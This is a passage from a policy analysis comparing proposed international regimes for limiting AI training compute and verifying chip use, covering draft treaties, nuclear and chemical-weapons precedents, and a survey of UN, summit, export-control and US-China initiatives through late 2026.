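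A state that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it names. Under MIRI's draft, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But every challenge inspection would need a consensus of the council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, where the other would most want to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a better rule, under which challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote to stop them.

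Suppose inspectors find 47,000 chips at a site registered with 50,000. The operator says it sent the other 3,000 away for repair. The agency reports the discrepancy to the state and asks for an explanation, which MIRI's draft would require within five days, half the time the CWC allows. The state sends invoices and serial numbers, and the agency checks them with the repair company. If the records don't match, the agency passes the evidence from both sides to the council.

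At 40% utilisation, the 3,000 missing H100s would take about 2.6 years to complete 10^26 operations, so a shortfall at one site doesn't suggest an imminent breach. Eight similar shortfalls would be more alarming, because 24,000 chips could reach that total in four months. If the eight sites were in different countries, only the agency would have the information to notice the pattern.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that a state in confirmed breach first correct the problem and accept closer monitoring. If the state refused, the council would announce its finding to all members, and their export authorities would stop chip shipments. MIRI's draft would also let the council require a state to give up hardware. As a last resort, the draft would authorise members to sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons and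 say what would make it stop, and the council would review the attack.

### Limits, members and penalties

A lighter design leaves most of this work to national regulators. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or training runs, if their rules and enforcement met minimum standards. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. The proposal is modeled on international bodies in aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), these bodies monitor whether states adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them.

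International penalties often fail because governments have to agree to impose them. Trager and colleagues would require states to write the trade restrictions into national law to be certified, so penalties would apply unless governments acted together to stop them. The idea is clever, but the import ban looks harder to apply than a ban on selling chips, because a customs officer can't tell which AI system helped design a product.

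An even lighter arrangement would have no central body. Regulators would accept one another's licences and test results, so a developer with approval in one country wouldn't need to repeat the process in another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists criteria for judging a country's capacity for this kind of cross-border cooperation, including membership of an international arrangement for recognising certificates, a signed cooperation agreement with another country that covers AI, and joint investigations. Mutual recognition would save companies money but do little to reassure a suspicious rival, because each state would be vouching for its own companies.

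| Design | Limit on training | Members | Inspection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Extra scrutiny above about 10^26 operations | Probably American allies first, without China | Document checks and remote monitoring, with site audits later | No imports of the most advanced chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A ban above a ceiling that experts would revise | Worldwide | Supply-chain audits, reviews of computing logs and limits built into chips | Fines and seizure of chips |
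| MIRI's draft | Approval above 10^22 operations and a ban above 10^24 | The United States and China in charge, open to all states | Continuous monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, plus challenge inspections | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, military action |
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum safety standards, with no compute figure | Possibly a small group at first, for civilian AI only | The agency assesses states, and national regulators inspect companies | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |

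The compute limit largely determines how intrusive the rest of the regime has to be. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is about a five-hundredth of the largest known training run, so inspectors would have to look for clusters worth only about $500,000 at 2025 prices. A regime with a limit of 10^26 could concentrate on a few large companies.

The regime's purpose also affects which countries have to join. Belfield's system could do some good with a dozen members, because each one would supervise the developers on its own territory. MIRI's system fails if any country builds superintelligence, whether or not that country has signed. This is why MIRI's plan is worldwide and backed by the threat of force, but it also makes the plan much harder to agree on.

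### How earlier treaties chose their numbers

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a loss of nuclear material its inspections must be able to detect. This is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of someone making a bomb can't be ruled out. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* gives the values as 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium of lower enrichment, which needs more processing before use in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for material lost during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass needed for a chain reaction.

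The CWC covers chemicals that ordinary industry also uses, so its thresholds depend on commerce as well as danger. A plant must declare chemicals that pose a significant risk but have few large-scale commercial uses above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. Regular inspections start at ten times those amounts. For chemicals that industry may produce in bulk, the declaration threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

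An AI agreement could copy this approach by setting a low threshold for declarations, a higher one for inspections, and separate thresholds for especially dangerous kinds of model. The revoked American order similarly set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

Some treaties set limits that the parties can check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. MIRI's draft takes more of a risk by requiring states to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Its commentary says that intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, that finding those with 1,000 is uncertain, and that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

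MIRI defends its 16-H100 threshold mainly on the grounds that such a small cluster is slow. Running in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations. The threshold would also leave hobbyists alone, since few individuals own that many chips. But a developer with 100 hidden chips could reach the prohibited level in about four months, and MIRI acknowledges that inspectors might struggle to find them.

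The IAEA's definition would be hard to transfer to AI because nobody can calculate how much compute a model needs to help design a pathogen, whereas physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. An agency that tried to find the amount of compute for which it "cannot exclude" a dangerous ability might arrive at a very low number, because specialised biological models need so little compute. Given this uncertainty, MIRI proposes a low limit with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

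### Where the nuclear comparison fails

An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing the stock, but copying a trained model leaves the original intact, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. Belfield replies that an agency can still monitor training, much as the IAEA monitors uranium enrichment, because training is a physical process that needs expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. This would work for future models, but an agency can't recall a model that a developer has already published. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict only large modifications to existing models, by banning further training that uses more than 10^23 operations.

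*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises the problem that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the foundation on which nuclear safeguards rest. An agency could copy the IAEA's institutions without gaining the IAEA's ability to identify what it is inspecting. It would need capability tests as well as compute totals, and those tests are much less reliable than weighing plutonium.

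AI chips also have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium. Belfield points out that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so a regime could ignore nearly all chips. But the chips it did cover would mostly be doing ordinary commercial work. A simple ban on possession would therefore be impractical, and inspectors would have to establish how people use the chips, but the tools for doing this are still immature.

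The most serious difference between plutonium and compute is that the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Eight kilograms of plutonium is still a sensible threshold decades after the IAEA adopted it. If better methods cut the plutonium needed for a bomb to a third each year, as they do with the compute needed for a given AI ability, the threshold would fall from 8 kg to about 300 g in three years. At the same rate, the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft would fall to about 0.6 of one chip. After a little over four years, 10^22 operations, which nobody would monitor, could produce a model as capable as one that takes the prohibited 10^24 today.

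A compute limit without a research ban mainly buys time, so MIRI also wants to ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Chip inspectors can't verify such a ban, so MIRI would use interviews, employment records and auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. These methods might work for large teams, but a few people with a good idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

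The IAEA's record is mixed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists enforcement failures among the common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". Belfield answers that, by most assessments, the agency has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. A system that keeps the number of nuclear states low is valuable despite some failures, but a treaty meant to prevent even one superintelligence would not achieve its purpose with the same failure rate.

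The agency also took a long time to develop. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it adopted its model inspection agreement about thirteen years after its founding. If an AI agency took that long and training methods kept improving at the current rate, they would reduce the compute needed for a given ability more than a millionfold in that time.

### Why a state might join

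As the leading state, the United States would have the most to lose under MIRI's draft. It would give up its technological lead, and its companies would have to stop training new frontier models. In return, it would get assurance that China had stopped too. Stopping alone would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, according to MIRI's 2025 estimate. An American government would probably accept this exchange only if it feared an uncontrollable AI more than it valued being ahead. Requiring licenses above 10^26 operations would be a much smaller sacrifice, since American developers already face laws in California and Europe with thresholds at or below that level.

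The main attraction for China is access to chips. Belfield notes that under his Secure Chips Agreement, the AI version of the NPT, a state that could prove its compliance would at least have a way out of the export controls. He still expects an agency to start without China because of general hostility, Chinese anger over the controls and Western fears of espionage. But an agency made up of American allies could not tell the United States much about its main rival.

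MIRI's draft would give China an equal vote and a veto, more than any other design offers. But it would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, and require American consent for transfers of chipmaking equipment. China would have to freeze its chip industry while it was still behind, and trust that the other restrictions justified the freeze.

A chip supplier such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea would lose sales to countries outside the agreement. The loss shrinks as more countries join, so suppliers have a reason to want wide membership. They also have considerable leverage, because any one of them could undermine the whole system by refusing to cooperate. Belfield thinks alliance with the United States and shared concern about China explain their current cooperation, and neither reason would obviously survive in a regime run jointly with China.

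Taiwan is a special case because many states don't recognise it. MIRI cites as a precedent the three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, which lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

A country without large data centres gives up little at first by joining. It gains some protection against dangerous AI from abroad, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could inspect companies on behalf of states that lack the staff. But it might do better by staying out and letting developers train models there without supervision, which Belfield compares to acting as a tax haven. This works only if the country can get chips, so banning chip exports to non-members would remove most of the incentive to stay out, though smuggling would restore some of it.

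### Secrecy, hidden chips and unequal power

Armed forces are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their computing centres. Trager and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing a regime for civilian AI only, which they consider easier to regulate and a useful testing ground for military agreements. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that national AI laws also frequently exempt defence and national security, which governments then regulate separately and often in secret. Exempting military AI makes an international agreement easier to sign, but governments could then evade it by moving a large training run to a military site.

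MIRI's proposed regime would cover military sites, but it would rely more on automated monitoring there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. There is a precedent in a Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors stay outside a former missile factory and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving it, but not enter. At a data centre, inspectors outside the fence could measure electricity use and network traffic. Those measurements might show that no very large training run was under way, but they wouldn't provide the detailed evidence that a civilian site could.

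States may see inspections as a threat to their sovereignty. Soviet leaders rejected on-site inspections for much of the Cold War. Companies may object too, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Supporters can reply that states have accepted nuclear inspections for decades in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues also propose making oversight less intrusive by having each country's own regulator deal with its companies.

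That reply doesn't help MIRI's draft much. The treaty's council could amend it without the consent of ordinary members, who could only make recommendations. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. MIRI concedes that these withdrawal terms go beyond the precedents it found. The draft would also authorize attacks on countries that never signed it. MIRI defends these terms by pointing to the danger of extinction, so a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept them.

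Undeclared chips would weaken any agreement from the start. Epoch AI couldn't trace about 4.5 million chips to an owner. Most are probably in ordinary businesses, but if they are about as fast as H100s, half a percent of the total could complete 10^26 operations in four months. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared sites a critical challenge and examines whether a state could hide one under the sea.

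Belfield answers that chips become outdated within a few years, so a developer needs a steady supply of new ones to stay competitive. This is reassuring if the goal is to supervise the frontier, but less so if the goal is to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, because better training methods make old chips more useful. MIRI argues that the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. It would search for them using sales records, electricity data, intelligence and interviews with data-centre builders, and it thinks locating the largest sites would take only days or weeks.

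Domestic production creates a similar gap. In 2024 Belfield reported that most assessments put an independent Chinese supply chain years or decades away. But even a tenth of the AI chips China is estimated to produce in 2026 would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, so it could escape a chip embargo without full independence. Withholding chips is therefore a weak penalty against China, even if it still works against most other countries. MIRI proposes putting inspectors in chip factories and halting production wherever they can't track the output, but doing so in China would require China's consent.

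Countries that depend on imported chips worry that suppliers will use the rules for their own ends. The United States has already bargained with its export controls in trade talks. An independent agency could limit such abuse by judging which countries comply, as the IAEA does for nuclear exports. But Belfield's agreement would permit sales to compliant states without requiring them, so a supplier could still refuse a country for political reasons. MIRI's draft goes a little further, with a presumption that the agency will approve chip sales between members.

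Any of these regimes would also start from a very unequal distribution of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that his agreement could attract the same criticism as the NPT, which lets some states keep a dangerous technology and denies it to others. He suggests that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the agreement. To address this, he proposes that the agency also spread the benefits of AI through training, shared computing facilities and joint projects. The IAEA has a similar double role in nuclear energy.

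The value of a promise to share benefits depends on how much money and how many chips are committed to it, and Belfield doesn't say how much of either there should be. MIRI's ceiling would at least apply equally to every country, but companies could keep using models they trained before the agreement, and most of the largest of these models belong to American and Chinese developers.

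## What international bodies have done so far

No international body limits the compute used to train AI models, and none inspects the places where AI chips end up. The European Union enforces a training-compute threshold, but only for models on its own market. Elsewhere, governments have mostly agreed to study AI's risks, exchange information and hold further meetings. The closest thing to a worldwide compute threshold is a limit on the speed of exported computers, which an export-control group adopted about twenty years ago with military uses in mind.

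### Advice to the United Nations

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and asked them to consider a new international agency for AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the experts did not yet recommend one. They wrote that nobody had made the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had little desire for an expensive new organisation. They instead proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

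The advisers also doubted that the nuclear model would work for AI. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the advisers expected AI weapons to be neither. This objection applies more strongly to tracking finished models than to monitoring the training of new ones.

The advisers said that member states might need a stronger institution if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible signs included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and systems in use that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. Another was evidence of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024. They did not say how to measure any of these signs or who would decide that one had appeared. They accepted that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge, so they wanted experts to keep a continuous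 watch. Even with that watch, an agency would take years to build, as the IAEA did.

The advisers named risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions as a first topic for the policy dialogue. They called for agreement on what to prevent and did not address compute. Starting there makes sense, because a regulator can't choose a sensible compute threshold until it knows which AI abilities it is worried about.

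### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In the panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, the co-chairs warn that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

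The panel treats compute mainly as a measure of who holds power over AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, though these shares don't show who rents the chips. An agreement without those two countries would cover at most about a tenth of that computing power.

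The panel did not recommend a compute threshold or a verification system because its co-chairs declined to recommend any policy, arguing that doing so would politicise their role as a source of evidence. The panel could still help without recommending policy by studying how much compute models have needed to reach a given dangerous ability, a factual question on which governments have very little evidence. The panel's planned brief on how well different governance instruments work would be a natural place to examine thresholds.

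The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 UN member states were invited. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, Secretary-General António Guterres's priorities for the meeting were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The American delegate, a White House adviser, emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

The main result of the Geneva talks was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China and will be most useful to other countries. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, found the Geneva talks abstract. Others saw them as the first real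 opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance.

In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House takes to mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and compatible incident reports. Countries could add a common method of counting training operations for compute thresholds. They have no such standard now, and a country could adopt one without accepting any limit on its own developers.

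The dialogue may not last long enough to do this. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year term.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, at a Special Summit on AI Safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Its proposed contents include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica (2026), which republished the UN's report. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year.

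The proposal for independent oversight goes further than the 2024 advice, but it does not define which models count as advanced. Negotiators will have to settle that before anyone can oversee those models. A training-compute threshold would be the easiest definition to write. A capability threshold would fit the purpose of oversight more closely, but governments would first have to agree on the tests.

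A year is enough time to agree on voluntary principles, but it is very little time to negotiate an agreement that includes inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for an agreement.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of sale. Exporting countries have not offered such a power. End-use monitoring gives the seller's government some control over the buyer, and Mottley was asking for the reverse. Small countries have little leverage to obtain this alone, although a group of them might have enough.

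### From Seoul to the Paris Call

Governments came closest to agreeing on thresholds at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to identify the thresholds at which a leading model would pose severe risks without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

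Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu), promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds and use compute as a secondary measure. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, called for new tests once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, so governments can't treat them as a common standard.

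The next summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, attracted more signatories by asking less of them. eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that listed voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitment to regulate. A day earlier, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to turn them into binding law. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027.

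France gathered a smaller group of six countries and ten companies, which signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The governments with the most computing power, the United States and China, did not sign.

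At the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, and argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. This would give the Call a penalty similar to the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose. But a customs or market regulator can enforce a principle only if it can tell whether a company has broken it, and the phrase "where appropriate" is open to interpretation.

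### Company reports, a convention and joint tests

The G7, a group of large advanced economies, has relied on voluntary disclosure. It adopted a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has collected companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

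The G7's digital ministers updated this reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' AI discussions concentrated on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. A questionnaire like this would be an easy way to collect training-compute totals in a common format. It would cover only companies that chose to answer, and outsiders would have to trust the figures those companies gave.

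The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it. Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban uses incompatible with these principles. They report to one another on what they have done. The convention has no compute threshold or inspectors.

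Two exemptions would make the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence a poor basis for compute thresholds or end-use monitoring. The convention does not cover national defence, and it generally excludes research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A training-compute threshold is meant to apply during development, before a system is in use.

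Government testing bodies cooperate more closely. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of AI safety institutes. China was not among them. The members have run joint exercises to check whether different teams testing the same model get similar results. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, and it now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

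The network's work is relevant to capability thresholds because an international rule based on tests would require laboratories in different countries to agree on the results. The network does not count training compute or look for chips. Its members have different access to models. The American institute has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A June 2026 executive order created a separate, classified process for deciding which models the US government wants to see early. As long as the criteria stay secret, foreign institutes can't know whether they include compute.

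Governments have also commissioned a shared scientific account, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Bengio chairs it. The January 2025 edition discussed checks built into hardware, which might one day help verify international agreements, but found that reliable versions did not yet exist. The 2026 edition, like the UN panel's report, makes no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues say that both reports identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Because Bengio leads both groups, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

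### Export controls by consensus

Export-control groups have agreed on technical limits for decades. The largest for conventional arms and dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and now has 42 member states and a small secretariat in Vienna. Experts from the member states propose items and technical limits for a common control list. The members adopt changes at a yearly meeting, and each government then writes the list into its own law.

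Each member also decides the licence applications it receives. Members tell one another about certain licences they have refused, which makes it harder for a rejected buyer to try another country unnoticed, but another member may still approve the sale.

The common list sets a kind of compute threshold by covering computers whose "adjusted peak performance", a speed weighted by processor type, exceeds a set limit. Since 2006 the members have raised this limit about 93-fold, from 0.75 trillion to 70 trillion weighted operations per second, to keep up with ordinary computers. This is evidence that many governments, including rivals, can agree on a compute figure and keep revising it.

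The figure would be of little use for AI. It counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, which matters for scientific and weapons simulations, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. A designer can therefore make a chip much faster at AI work without raising the figure. The limit also applies to each machine that crosses a border, but a developer can link many machines after they arrive. The United States put its own processing-performance limit for AI chips into national law without waiting for the group to agree on a better measure.

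The Wassenaar Arrangement would probably not have agreed to tighter export controls, because any member can block a change and Russia is a member. Western countries have used export controls against Russia's armed forces since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so it has little reason to help tighten them. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members. Even a unanimous decision would not bind Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, or several of the countries through which diverted chips may pass.

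Wassenaar offers advice on end-use monitoring and has published a list of the assurances that exporters commonly seek from buyers, such as a promise not to re-export the goods without permission. It employs no inspectors, so each exporting country has to check whether buyers keep these promises.

### Smaller groups

Countries that want tighter chip controls have adopted them outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, which requires consensus. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on equipment in 2023. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on more equipment and on quantum computers, and exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. The EU expanded its common control list in 2025 to include items that Wassenaar had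 not adopted.

This coordination is faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement's and includes most of the companies whose machines a new chip factory would need. It mainly limits how many advanced chips China can make. It reveals much less about what happens to chips after they are made, which the United States still checks largely alone.

Malaysia is a partial exception. Since July 2025, it has required anyone who exports American AI chips from its territory, or ships them through it, to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice. The rule followed American concern about diversion through South-East Asia. It gives local officials a reason to look at a shipment before it leaves. A smuggler who declares the chips as something else will not apply for the permit, so the rule depends on customs inspections.

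A larger group, Pax Silica, may soon keep shared records of shipments of chips and other goods. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, and Taiwan had separately endorsed its principles. Tanner and colleagues describe plans for a platform that would record where shipments came from and connect to the systems of customs authorities, ports and shippers. The pilot would begin in Panama, and other members would join if it worked. The State Department expected to fund three projects at between $1 million and $50 million each.

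The platform is meant to speed up trusted shipments, but its records could also help investigators trace chips through a chain of resellers. The records would be less useful once the chips had left the port, and they would not show how anyone used the chips. The Pax Silica declaration is also non-binding, and several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what the initiative offered without a public roadmap.

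### The United States and China

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, a subject Beijing had long wanted to reopen. That ruled out the most obvious bargain, in which China would accept verification in return for better access to chips.

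Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to create the channel. They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two sides, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The next exchange was due by November.

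Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would provide. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long, with little detail. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stable relations more durable through working-level contacts and crisis management.

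Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The comparison is encouraging in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years after setting up their hotline in 1963. But a hotline carries only what each side chooses to report, so an incident channel would not reveal a large training run that a Chinese or American laboratory concealed.

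On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing methods could eventually support a capability threshold. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

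Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, saying the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the official Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

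Neither account mentions a shared compute limit or a way to verify one, and neither describes a separate working session of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November. The military pledge would be especially hard to check because an outsider who observes an attack can't tell whether a person or a machine made the decision. Counting chips would not help, since a targeting system may need very little compute.

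Bessent discussed chips only as a matter of American policy. He said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that the government had curtailed remote access. The two countries were therefore discussing AI safety while the United States tightened its chip controls outside the talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

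### Countries that want more compute

Most governments have too little computing power to train a leading model, and many see that as the more urgent problem. Contributors sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Many countries have also had no say in the rules. In 2024 the UN advisers reviewed seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. A government left out of these initiatives can reasonably suspect that a compute threshold or an export limit will protect the lead of the countries that wrote it.

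Several proposals would give these countries shared computing. The UN advisers suggested a global fund to pay for a minimum shared facility to train small and medium-sized models, for example to teach farmers in their own languages. The fund would not try to provide the amounts of computing that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to obtain. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of GPUs, with money from governments, businesses and philanthropies. Chatham House favours "compute coalitions", in which countries share computing resources and expertise to depend less on the United States and China.

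A training-compute threshold near today's frontier would barely affect facilities of this kind. A region sharing 1,000 H100 chips would pay about $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. At 40% utilisation, the chips could train a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, in a day and a half. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take more than nine months, and 10^26 would take nearly eight years. The much lower limits in the strictest treaty proposals, however, would require inspectors at such a facility.

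Countries that favour controls worry that the owner of the chips could later resell them or rent them to someone else. A shared public facility would be easier to supervise than many small private purchases, because inspectors would have only one site and one set of customer records to check. The UN advisers also suggested that the fund could build tools for security and safety testing into what it paid for. This resembles the IAEA's arrangement, in which countries accept inspections in return for civilian nuclear technology. A similar arrangement for computing power would be lopsided if only the recipients accepted inspections, because the United States and China hold most of it.

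China and the United States are competing to offer something to these countries. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China presents itself as helping others build their own AI. Speakers in the Brookings discussion noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and said it was more for show than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models.

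The American offer centres on Pax Silica and access to American products. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that this access would continue. Such reassurance also matters for monitoring, because a country is more likely to accept inspections in return for chips or models if it believes the supplier won't later withdraw them for unrelated reasons.

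### Results by body

The table includes verification of any kind, since few of these bodies have considered end-use monitoring of chips by itself.

| Body or process | Compute threshold | End-use monitoring or other verification | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body, 2024 | None recommended; called for early work on risk thresholds | Discussed for a possible future agency, but not recommended | Plans for a panel, a dialogue and an AI office |
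| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | None recommended | None recommended | Evidence on risks and on who holds computing power |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | None agreed | None agreed | A proposal to connect existing initiatives |
| Bridgetown summit, 2026 | None agreed | Guterres recommended independent oversight of advanced models | A call for a risk framework within a year |
| AI summits from Seoul to Delhi | Ministers agreed in Seoul to identify risk thresholds, but adopted none | None agreed | Voluntary promises and company safety frameworks |
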